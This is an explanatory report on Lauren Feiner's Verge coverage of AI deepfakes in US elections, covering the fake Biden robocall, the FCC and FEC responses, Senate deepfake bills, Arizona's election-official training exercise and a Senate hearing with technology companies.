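# Lauren Feiner's coverage of AI deepfakes in US elections and political advertising

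## Feiner's reporting and the fake Biden robocall

Lauren Feiner covers technology policy from Washington for The Verge, an American technology news site. Roush (2024) reported her appointment in *The Verge hires Feiner as senior policy reporter* on 29 January 2024, eight days after thousands of people in New Hampshire received a robocall from a fake Joe Biden. She had previously covered technology policy at CNBC for five years, writing about antitrust, privacy and content moderation.

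The Verge collected its 2024 stories on AI and election disinformation on one page, including three by Feiner. In the spring, she covered a Senate committee's vote for three bills about AI in elections and an exercise in Arizona that simulated AI attacks on election offices. In August, she covered a telephone company's settlement over the Biden call. Her colleagues wrote the site's other main reports on the call. Emma Roth covered the federal ruling on AI voices in February, and Gaby Del Valle covered the proposed penalty in May, in *Political consultant behind the Joe Biden deepfake robocalls faces $6 million fine*.

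A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. One way to make a deepfake is voice cloning, in which software uses recordings of a person to produce new speech in that person's voice. Two federal agencies help police political deepfakes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, radio and television, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law in federal elections. Neither has general power over lying in politics. The New Hampshire case went to the FCC because the fake Biden message was a robocall, an automated phone call that plays an artificial or recorded voice.

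### The calls of 21 January 2024

The calls went out on a Sunday evening, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, to people likely to vote Democratic. A voice like President Biden's called Republican efforts to draw Democrats into the primary "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite Biden phrase. It then told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." This was false, since people who vote in the primary can still vote in November. The advice also worked against the president's own supporters, who were campaigning to get his name written in on the ballot.

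The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account of how the calls came about, drawing on emails and text messages that investigators obtained from the people involved. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states, planned the calls over a weekend. On Friday he asked Voice Broadcasting, a firm that sells automated calls, to make perhaps 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew AI tools. By 10:13 the acquaintance had sent back two versions in Biden's voice, and later that day Kramer's father paid $150 for them through Venmo.

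The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a street magician in New Orleans, who told NBC News the story a month later in *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him to make the fake* (2024). Carpenter used ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service. He said the audio took less than twenty minutes and cost $1 to make, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake*.

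Kramer chose the number as carefully as the voice. He spoofed the calls, meaning that they showed a false number on the recipient's caller ID. Kramer told investigators that he wanted a New Hampshire area code, because people there would be more likely to answer, and a number belonging to someone connected with the Biden write-in campaign. He found one in the campaign's FEC filings. It belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party. The FCC did not name her, but Amrita Khalid had already identified her in The Verge as Kathy Sullivan. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a line telling recipients to call that number to stop further calls. Sullivan got the first call from a recipient at about 6:17 p.m. and ten more by eight, while she was out at dinner.

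The message passed from Kramer to Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed calls to carriers that could place them on the public telephone network. One of them, Lingo Telecom, originated 3,978 of the 9,581 calls, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). The last call went out at 7:12 p.m.

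Kramer says he did all this as a warning. In an interview that Fortune (2024) published, he said "maybe I'm a villain today" but expected the result to be a better democracy. Testifying in 2025, he called the robocall "my one good deed this year" and said he was responding to the number of people phoning him about using AI in campaigns without any rules. He had also done ballot-access work for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger in the primary, but insisted that the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the robocalls.

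The record fits poorly with Kramer's claim that the calls were a warning. On the Monday morning, he texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the comment "shhhhhhh", and Carpenter later swore that Kramer had said nobody could trace the call because of the spoofing. Kramer compared himself to a tester who gets past airport security to expose its flaws. But such a tester reports the flaws, and Kramer kept silent for five weeks, until three days after Carpenter went public. He also cited Biden's easy win to deny that the calls had kept anyone at home. That is weak evidence, since Biden could have won easily even if some voters stayed home.

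### The FCC's ruling on cloned voices

On 8 February 2024 the FCC released *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a declaratory ruling (a statement of how existing law applies). The agency had opened its inquiry into the subject the previous November, before the New Hampshire calls made the work more urgent.

The FCC applied the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which forbids "any telephone call to any residential telephone line using an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has given prior express consent, or the call is an emergency or falls under an exemption. A parallel provision covers mobile phones. Congress defined neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded". The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking the words. It cited a 2023 decision by the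 Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that described an artificial voice under the Act as including a human-sounding voice that AI originates. It also relied on its own earlier decision about "soundboard" calls, in which a live operator picks recorded clips to play. The FCC had found that the Act still covered those calls despite the operator's presence, and it saw no reason to treat an AI that converses like a live agent any differently.

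A caller who uses a cloned voice must therefore get the recipient's consent in advance, and in writing if the call is telemarketing. The message must begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 per violation, and a court can triple the sum if the caller acted knowingly or wilfully. State attorneys general can also sue, and 26 of them had urged the FCC to adopt this reading. The FCC can impose fines too. In 2023 it fined two political operatives, John Burkman and Jacob Wohl, more than $5 million under the same Act for robocalls that used ordinary recordings to discourage voting in 2020.

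News coverage tended to describe the ruling as a ban. Roth's *The FCC bans robocalls with AI-generated voices* (February 2024) did so in its headline but explained the consent condition in the text. A legal commentary on JD Supra criticized such headlines because callers with consent may use as much synthetic speech as they like.

The ruling protects elections imperfectly because it requires consent but doesn't address whether the message is deceptive. A candidate who clones their own voice to read out the correct polling hours needs permission from everyone on the list, although a volunteer could dial by hand and lie in their own voice without needing permission under this Act. The ruling also left in place FCC rules that allow non-commercial callers, including campaigns, to play up to three artificial or prerecorded messages in thirty days to a residential landline without prior consent.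 The caller must still give a true identity and honour requests to stop. Kramer did neither, so the exemption would probably not have helped him, but a more careful caller imitating a consenting politician could use it.

The Act already covered Kramer's calls without the new reading, because Voice Broadcasting played an audio file, and a file is "prerecorded" whether a person or an AI produced the sound. The ruling settled, as far as the FCC could settle it, the status of AI that generates its speech during the call. That speech might not count as "prerecorded", in which case the Act would cover it only if it counts as "artificial".

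### What the fines rested on

In May 2024 the FCC proposed fining Kramer $6 million and Lingo $2 million, but not under the February ruling. The law firm Cooley pointed this out at the time in *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024). After the FCC made Kramer's fine final, Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) noted that the agency had accused neither party of breaking the TCPA. The FCC's own documents support both accounts.

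Kramer's fine rests on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids causing misleading caller ID information to appear with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The offence would have been the same if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. The FCC did not have to show that recipients had withheld consent or that any voter had believed the message, because an intent to deceive is enough. Investigators checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and found that all 3,000 displayed Sullivan's number. The agency set a base fine of $1,000 for each of those calls, as it had in earlier spoofing cases, and doubled it because the conduct was serious.

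Kramer's conduct was unlawful because the calls displayed a false number. The FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence that he meant to deceive, and it listed the misuse of AI to imitate the president among its reasons for a heavier penalty.

The case against Lingo was further still from deepfakes. Since June 2021 the FCC has required carriers to run a caller ID authentication system called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks. The carrier that puts a call onto the network signs the caller ID information cryptographically and attaches a grade, which the FCC explains as follows:

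| Grade | What the originating carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number shown |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number |
| C | It has no relationship with whoever originated the call, as with traffic arriving from abroad |

The recipient's carrier decodes the signature sent with the call and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious. Lingo gave Kramer's calls an A. Baker Botts' *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI* summarises the allegation that Lingo had not checked for itself whether Life Corporation's customers had any right to the number. The false grade made carriers further down the line less likely to stop the calls. The FCC's notice based its charges against Lingo on 2,000 of them. One commissioner, who did not give the proposal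 unqualified approval, wrote in *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024) that the matter touched on election deepfakes but was "fundamentally" about oversight of STIR/SHAKEN.

Feiner took up the story in August 2024 with *Telecom will pay $1 million over deepfake Joe Biden robocall*, which reported that Lingo had settled for half the proposed sum. The company also agreed to follow the caller ID authentication rules strictly, including "know your customer" checks, and to verify more thoroughly the information it received from customers and upstream providers. The article gives the correct basis for the payment, though the headline alone could suggest that it was a penalty for the deepfake. It also accurately describes the February ruling as a ban on AI voices in robocalls "without recipients' consent". Feiner included that ruling as background, along with an FCC proposal for disclosure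 of AI in broadcast political ads.

Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, did more to blur the two subjects by arguing, in the statement Feiner quoted, that people should be able to tell when a voice on the line comes from AI. That is a reasonable position, but Lingo was accused of breaking a different rule. A carrier that fully complies with STIR/SHAKEN can still deliver a deepfake if the caller uses their own number.

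### The acquittal, the civil suit and the unpaid fine

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and for impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. He admitted to the jury that he had organised the calls, but argued in part that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, so the state's voter suppression law did not apply. The argument had some basis, as the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* explains. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional place in the calendar, the state voted early anyway, and Biden neither campaigned nor appeared on the ballot. But the party's national convention did eventually seat the state's delegates. On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every charge, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls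 found not guilty* (2025) reported. Because juries don't give reasons, it is not known whether the straw-poll argument led to the acquittal.

The League of Women Voters, which promotes voter registration and turnout, and three voters who had received the call had already sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo in March 2024. Lingo left the case by agreement. Voice Broadcasting and Life accepted a *Consent Judgment* (2025), acknowledging that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters". They must now keep a signed attestation for every caller ID that a client uses, check each campaign against it automatically, and have an employee listen to the recording before approving the calls. They must also drop any client who spoofs a number and report that client to the authorities. These duties address the cause more directly than any fine on Kramer, because Voice Broadcasting had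 handled the Biden recording in January 2024, if only to add the opt-out line, and sent it anyway.

Kramer never answered the suit, and a defendant who defaults concedes the facts alleged in the complaint. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge therefore recommended judgment against him on all four claims. The claims were voter intimidation under the Voting Rights Act, an artificial or prerecorded call without consent under the TCPA, and breaches of two state laws on political calls. Each voter was due $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under the state laws. The judge tripled each voter's total to $7,500 because she found, persuaded by the FCC's investigation, that Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters had recognised the call as a fake and had voted, but the sums are fixed by statute and require no proof of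 loss. Kramer's acquittal did not affect the civil claims because they arose under different statutes and needed proof only on the balance of probabilities.

The district court entered the judgment in November 2025 and barred Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. The League of Women Voters called the decision a "critical precedent" against the use of AI in elections, but that overstates its weight, because no one argued Kramer's side and the magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under the relevant section of the Voting Rights Act. Courts disagree on that question, and a defendant who appeared in court would certainly raise it.

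Within days, Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the voters the $22,500 and called the lawsuit a publicity stunt. He had not paid the FCC's $6 million fine either. The FCC cannot collect such a fine itself. If the fine is not paid within thirty days, the agency can refer the case to the Justice Department, which would have to go to court. The FCC did not answer the Associated Press's questions. A carrier with a business to protect did agree to pay the smaller of the two federal penalties over the robocall.

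### The FCC's reading after *McLaughlin*

A week after Kramer's acquittal, the Supreme Court weakened the February ruling without mentioning it. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* was a dispute about junk faxes, which the TCPA also covers. The Court had to decide whether a district court hearing a TCPA lawsuit must accept the FCC's interpretation of the Act. Seven federal appeals courts had held that it must (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos*, 2025). They reasoned that because the Hobbs Act allows only appeals courts to hear direct challenges to FCC orders, a district court could not set an order aside and had to follow it.

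The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three on 20 June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, district courts in civil enforcement cases must now interpret the statute themselves, while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's view. A company sued over an AI voice call can therefore argue that the FCC misinterpreted "artificial", and a judge is free to agree. Judges may also reach different answers, which a binding FCC ruling had prevented in much of the country.

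The FCC's reading will probably survive *McLaughlin*. It follows the ordinary sense of the word, the Ninth Circuit had reached a very similar one before the FCC ruled, and no commenter in the FCC's proceeding opposed it. The landline exemption for political calls also looks secure, because Congress expressly gave the FCC power to create exemptions, whereas *McLaughlin* concerned the agency's interpretation of words that Congress wrote. The reading is more open to challenge on conversational AI, where a defendant could argue that a system answering in real time is more like a live agent than a machine playing a message. Kramer's calls don't raise that problem because they were prerecorded. Four months after *McLaughlin*, the magistrate judge found him liable under the TCPA based on the statute's own text, which covers "prerecorded" voices.

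## Congress and the election regulators on AI in political ads

The robocall rules do not apply to deepfakes in television or internet ads. The FEC is the main regulator of campaign ads, and the dispute over whether campaign law already covers AI fakes began in 2023, before Feiner joined The Verge. The Verge's collection of its 2024 election stories includes none by her on the FEC, but she covered the parallel effort in the Senate.

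### Public Citizen's petition

On 16 May 2023 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to clarify that the federal law against fraudulent misrepresentation applies to deceptive AI campaign ads. The law makes it an offence, in the circumstances it lists, to falsely claim to speak or act for another candidate or party. Truthout's *FEC Faces Calls to Regulate Deceptive AI in Campaign Ads* traces the provision to the 1972 presidential election, when political operatives used forgeries against Democratic candidate Edmund Muskie.

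The commissioners first had to decide whether to invite public comment. On 22 June they split 3–3 along party lines, and a tie means no action. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023) reported that Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, called the result shocking "even for a notoriously feckless agency". Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, said the petitioners "should take this up with Congress", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Deepfake Campaign Ads Escape Regulators’ Scrutiny*.

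In a letter of 13 July, which Senator Luján's office (2023) published, lawmakers urged the commission to reconsider, and Public Citizen filed a new petition the same day. On 10 August the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comment, though they still disagreed about the law, and more than 2,000 comments arrived. According to The Verge's *FEC could limit AI in political ads ahead of 2024*, Dickerson, a Republican, told the August meeting that Congress had chosen not to let the FEC police candidates' lies about their opponents, and had ignored the commission's unanimous request for broader power over campaign fraud. Dara Lindenbaum, the Democrat who then chaired the commission, was also sceptical of the FEC's authority, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Seeks Comment on AI Petition After Earlier Deadlock* (2023).

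Public Citizen asked for less than a ban on political deepfakes. Its proposed rule, quoted in the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), applied only to candidates and their agents, and would have exempted any ad that clearly disclosed that AI had made the content and that the events were not real. The rule could have covered the fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former White House medical adviser, that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared in June 2023. But Public Citizen conceded in its comments to the FEC that the rule would not reach outside groups, such as Never Back Down, which supported DeSantis and imitated Trump's voice with AI in an ad.

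### Three bills in the Senate

In May 2024 Feiner reported that the Senate Rules Committee, which handles election legislation, had approved three bills sponsored by its chair, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act passed 11–0. It would direct the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports election offices, to write a report for those offices with help from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report would cover the risks of AI disinformation and the risks AI poses to cybersecurity and election administration. An amendment added a second report, on how AI had affected the 2024 elections.

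The two bills on campaign material each passed 9–2. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban certain deepfakes of federal candidates used to influence an election or raise money, with an exemption for satire. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require any political ad substantially created or changed by AI to carry a disclaimer saying so. Minor edits such as resizing or colour correction would not count. Klobuchar pointed out that although the ban could not cover satire, the disclaimer would at least let voters know that a satirical ad came from AI.

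Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins co-sponsored the ban, and Republican Lisa Murkowski co-sponsored the disclaimer bill. The 9–2 committee votes on the two bills still followed party lines, as Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* noted.

Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, supported the report for election offices and opposed the other two bills. She called them "over-inclusive" because they would cover speech beyond deepfakes that federal law had never regulated. In particular, she objected that the ban would restrict unpaid political speech, a restriction for which she saw no precedent in fifty years of campaign finance law.

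She was right about the bill's reach. The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), the version its sponsors reintroduced in the next Congress, applies to any "person, political committee, or other entity" that knowingly distributes a materially deceptive deepfake of a candidate for one of the forbidden purposes. That wording covers a voter who posts such a video for free as well as a campaign that buys airtime. This breadth may not be a fault, since a free post can mislead as many people as a paid ad.

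Under the bill, a deepfake counts as deceptive only if a reasonable person, given where it appeared, would believe the candidate really said or did what it shows, or would get a fundamentally different impression than from the unaltered original. News organisations may show a deepfake if they make clear that its authenticity is in doubt. The candidate can sue for damages or for an order stopping distribution, but must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. The satire exemption is the weakest part because the bill doesn't define satire, so a judge might have to decide within days of an election whether an ad qualifies.

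Fischer also argued that state legislatures were the better place for such rules. Klobuchar cited the states to argue for federal rules, saying that 14 of them had already enacted some form of labelling for AI content. But Feiner described this as action on state-level elections, and such laws would not cover races for Congress and the presidency.

Mark Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, feared that the country might be less protected in 2024 than in 2020. He said adversaries had learned that interference was cheap, Americans had become more willing to believe outrageous theories, and AI gave bad actors new tools. This is a better argument for vigilance than for the bills, since a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to attach a disclaimer. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that democracy would suffer if deepfakes were everywhere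 and nobody believed election results. He wanted the bills finished in time for the election. Feiner stressed in her opening paragraph how little time remained, with votes still needed in the full Senate and the House. Congress passed none of the three bills before November.

### The FEC's decision of September 2024

The FEC answered Public Citizen on 19 September 2024, fourteen months after the second petition. The provision in question, 52 U.S.C. 30124, contains two prohibitions.

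Subsection (a) applies to candidates for federal office, their employees and agents, and organisations they control. They may not fraudulently present themselves as "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for or on behalf of" another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Since 2002, the FEC has interpreted "damaging" to mean that the communication is intended to suppress votes for whoever is misrepresented. Subsection (b) applies to everyone, but only forbids posing as the representative of a candidate or party to raise money.

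The commissioners voted 3–1, with two abstentions, against starting work on a new regulation, according to the American Association of Political Consultants' *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. They then voted 5–1 to approve a notice closing the petition and an interpretive rule. Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, cast the only vote against, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024).

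The FEC's interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), calls the statute "technology neutral". Whether someone uses AI, a forged signature or a doctored document, the legal question is whether they falsely present themselves as acting for another candidate or party. A regulation normally goes through public notice and comment and then has the force of law, while an interpretive rule only explains how an agency reads existing law. The FEC issued this rule without notice and comment, and its text states that it binds neither the commission nor the public.

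Sean Cooksey, the Republican chairman, thought the commission could not lawfully have done more. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, he argued that section 30124 forbids lying about whom one speaks for, and that a fake recording of an opponent is closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. He took the bills then before Congress as further evidence that the FEC lacked the power Public Citizen wanted it to use. He also said the agency had no technical expertise in AI, had not yet handled any enforcement matter or advisory opinion involving it, and would probably lose a First Amendment challenge to a ban.

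Lindenbaum and her fellow Democrat Shana Broussard also voted for the rule but saw it differently. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard* (2024), they welcomed it as useful clarity before the election but called it "a small piece of the puzzle". They hoped Congress would pass the Senate bills, though they doubted that a rogue actor would obey a disclaimer requirement.

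Public Citizen had already rejected the compromise when the draft appeared. In the group's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Weissman accused the commission of preparing to "punt on a simple request" and insisted that deceptive deepfakes fell exactly within its existing authority. The argument depends on whether a campaign that makes an opponent appear to speak is claiming to speak for that opponent. The interpretive rule confirms that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, which hardly anyone had disputed, but it does not explicitly answer this question.

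Cooksey's reading of the statute is the more convincing one, because the statute concerns the authority a speaker claims, not the truth of what the speaker says. His practical reasons are weaker now than when he gave them. He described the dangers as mostly theoretical and noted that careful viewers could still spot a fake, but by June 2026 the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) described campaigns' AI imitations as almost indistinguishable from real people. His constitutional argument against the petition is also weaker than he suggested. He relied on the Supreme Court's view that disclosure restricts speech less than a ban does, but the petition would have let a campaign escape liability by disclosing.

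### One deepfake under the statute

Suppose a realistic AI video shows Jones, a Senate candidate, promising to abolish Social Security. Jones never said it, and the video would lose her votes.

If Smith releases a deepfake of his opponent, Jones, with a line saying that his campaign paid for it, he has lied about her but has not claimed to speak for her. He is therefore probably safe under section 30124, whether or not he adds a disclaimer about AI. Cooksey's statement cites a 1993 case in which the FEC found that a satirical mailer that falsely attributed words to a candidate was not a violation, because it named its real source. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* explains that federal law requires sponsors to identify themselves on many political ads, but those notices need not mention AI.

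If Smith hides his role and makes the video look like a release from Jones's own campaign, the case resembles one from the 2000 election. The campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican in California, sent a letter on what appeared to be the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats, attacking her Democratic opponent. The true sender appeared only in very small print on the back flap of the envelope, and the FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. An AI disclaimer would not protect Smith, because real campaigns use AI too and viewers would still think the video came from Jones.

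If Smith leaves off the sponsor's name, the result is less certain. In 2014 the FEC considered a website that damaged a candidate named Aanestad and found no fraudulent misrepresentation, because nothing on the site suggested that it came from Aanestad. By that reasoning, an anonymous deepfake may break the rules on identifying sponsors without violating section 30124.

Subsection (a) does not apply to an independent group or a private citizen who releases the same video, with or without a notice, unless they are acting as Smith's agents. Subsection (b) would apply only if they asked for money in the name of Jones or a party. In 2010, a federal court applied subsection (b) to the founder of the "Republican Victory Committee", who had raised nearly $50,000 while falsely implying that the donations were for the Republican Party.

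| Who releases the video | Section 30124, if the video names its true source | Section 30124, if it poses as Jones's campaign | The proposed Senate ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's campaign | Probably no violation | Probable violation | Applies, unless satire |
| An independent group | No violation | No violation, unless it seeks money | Applies, unless satire |
| A private citizen | No violation | No violation, unless they seek money | Applies, unless satire |

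A prominent AI disclaimer might keep a video from falling under the Senate bill's ban by stopping a reasonable person from believing it, but the bill doesn't guarantee that. Section 30124 also wouldn't have covered the Biden robocall if Kramer's account is true, because he said he wasn't acting for any campaign and the message didn't ask for money.

### The FCC's proposal for radio and television

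The FCC tried to require broadcasters to disclose AI-generated content in political ads. Rosenworcel announced the plan in May 2024, and the commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines in July to formally propose it. The rule would have required broadcasters to ask anyone buying political airtime whether the ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, to tell the audience on air, according to CommLawCenter's *FCC Attempts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Political Advertising*. It would not have banned any ads. Gaby Del Valle wrote The Verge's story about the proposal.

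The plan covered radio and television but not streaming services, because the FCC has no comparable authority over internet video. The same ad could therefore carry a notice on a local station but not on a streaming service. Rosenworcel's spokesman told the Associated Press (2024) that the proposal went as far as the agency's jurisdiction allowed and that he hoped lawmakers would build on it. Stations would also have depended on ad buyers to answer honestly.

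Opponents questioned whether the FCC should be involved. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, said the plan echoed an initiative backed by the Democratic National Committee, and objected to new controls on political speech so close to an election. FIRE (2024), a free speech organisation, told the FCC that campaign communications were historically and legally the FEC's responsibility and that the FEC was already considering the issue. FIRE's comments are dated 19 September 2024, the day the FEC decided not to write a regulation. Weintraub, the only FEC commissioner who voted against that day's interpretive rule, supported the FCC's effort, according to Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes*.

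FIRE had a point about how the agencies usually divide their work, but the FCC was proposing duties for broadcasters, which it does regulate. The objections also left no clear place to take a proposal. Dickerson had referred Public Citizen to Congress, Fischer preferred the states, and FIRE pointed to an agency whose chairman said it lacked the power.

### The position in December 2026

The FCC's proposal has not produced a rule. Carr became the agency's chairman in January 2025, which made adoption unlikely. Wiley wrote in an alert on 30 June 2026 that federal law "does not yet regulate" deepfake political ads, and there has been no sign since then of the proposal being revived. Axios reported that month in *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) that some campaigns voluntarily disclose their use of AI.

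The FEC promised to deal with AI case by case when it closed the petition, but it has been unable to apply that policy because it lost its quorum in spring 2025. It needs at least four commissioners to approve enforcement actions or issue advisory opinions, and only two remain, both Democrats. In July 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, sent the FEC a request about AI. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026) cited their request in reporting that the commission could not enforce the law before the midterms.

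That may soon change. On 1 December the Senate Rules Committee sent two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the full Senate, where confirmation looks likely, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). They would inherit more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing an action. With exactly four members, the commission would need all four to agree on any enforcement action, and it has already deadlocked once on AI.

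In Congress, Klobuchar and four colleagues from both parties reintroduced the ban on deceptive deepfakes on 31 March 2025. It went to the Rules Committee and had not moved by June 2026, according to LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025). Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, has a companion bill in the House. Senator Klobuchar's office announced in *Klobuchar, Collins & Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines* that she, Collins and Mark Kelly of Arizona had also reintroduced the bill for election offices. The AI Transparency in Elections Act appears not to have been reintroduced.

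Any of these bills that has not passed will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both chambers. Joe Morelle of New York, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees federal elections, has a separate bill that would require disclosure of AI in political ads. He said in Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority. A disclosure requirement is easier to defend in court than a ban, and Murkowski's sponsorship in 2024 suggests it can attract some Republican support. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

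## What officials prepared for and what the campaigns brought

Congress and federal regulators made no new rules for AI ads before the 2024 election, so election offices and technology companies had to prepare for deepfakes with the powers they already had. Feiner reported from Arizona on the election offices in May and from the Senate on the companies in September.

### The Arizona exercise

On 9 May 2024, the office of Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, had journalists play county election officials for a day. Feiner took part and described it in *Election officials are role-playing AI threats to keep them from undermining democracy* (The Verge, 2024).

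Her account opens on a simulated Election Day. In the morning, a familiar voice from the secretary of state's office relays a court order to keep polling places open until 9 p.m. Hours later, an email says the message was fake, the polls must close immediately, and the county should submit its results as soon as possible. An official who knows the law has reason to doubt the email too, however convincing it looks, because counties must wait to submit results until an hour after the polls close or until they have tabulated the day's results.

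Another timed exercise simulated the months before the election in less than an hour. Each group had $30,000 to spend on protections such as a firewall for the elections website, active shooter training or mental health support for staff. The organisers then announced a series of crises, including a flood of public information requests, a disinformation campaign, complaints about missing mail ballots and messages asking for login details. The right protections prevented some of these, but no group could afford every protection. MacDonald-Evoy (2024), in *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery*, recalled a team in the fictional Citrus County choosing between more cybersecurity and more staff training as its money ran out. Feiner found the pace overwhelming, and an official told the journalists that real election workers had been given even less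 time.

Arizona election workers trained with deepfakes in December 2023. According to Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024), ten teams of roughly eight to ten people from 14 of the state's 15 counties took part. A team that bought anti-phishing training escaped a simulated phishing attack, but might then have nothing left to spend on a backup communications system.

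Between exercises, AI experts showed the journalists what free online tools could do. One presenter used a reporter's LinkedIn profile to generate a personal email to them, with a phishing link disguised as a LinkedIn address in the signature. The presenter then used an image generator to make a picture of the reporter in a prison jumpsuit, placed it in a false story on a page resembling The New York Times, and cloned the reporter's voice from a podcast. The audience also watched a deepfake of Fontes speaking fluent German and French, which he cannot do.

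The security operations manager in Fontes's office said the aim was to "desensitize" officials to the strangeness of AI. Fontes wanted them to be as wary of it as most people are of an email from a "Nigerian prince". He also wanted the public to be "vigilant but not mistrustful", because people who stop believing anything may also lose confidence in real results. His evidence that the training worked was anecdotal. He said people who had attended in December saw newer tools as "a logical progression", while first-time viewers found them frightening.

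Feiner gave staffing and safety as much weight as the technology. She cited figures from Issue One, a nonpartisan group, showing that 12 of Arizona's 15 counties, with 98% of the state's population, had new election officials since November 2020. Harassment after the 2020 election had helped drive people out. In February 2024, police arrested a California man accused of leaving a threatening message on a Maricopa County official's personal phone. The turnover made fake instructions more dangerous, because a newcomer is less likely to recognise a colleague's habits or know when the law lets a county submit its results.

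### The companies before the Senate

On 18 September 2024, 48 days before the election, the Senate Intelligence Committee questioned Kent Walker of Google, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta about foreign interference. The committee also invited X, which did not send anyone. All four companies were among the 27 that had signed a voluntary accord in Munich against deceptive AI in that year's elections. Mark Warner, the committee's chair, said the results had been uneven and that some signatories had ignored his letters asking what they had done.

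The companies had seen foreign governments use AI, but without much effect so far. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's transcript, *Open Hearing* (2025), Walker said foreign states were experimenting with AI to find software vulnerabilities and to write phishing emails, fake news articles and social media posts, but he had not seen it cause "a sea change". Clegg said AI tactics had not impeded Meta's ability to disrupt foreign campaigns. Smith said a Russian group had that morning posted an AI-altered video in which Vice President Kamala Harris appeared to say things at a rally that she had never said.

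Smith expected the greatest danger in the last 48 hours before the vote. He based this on Slovakia, where a fake recording of a pro-European party leader talking with a journalist appeared two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. Smith blamed a Russian group, and said that on the same day a senior Russian official had accused the United States of plotting to steal the election. Warner was just as worried about the 48 hours after the polls closed.

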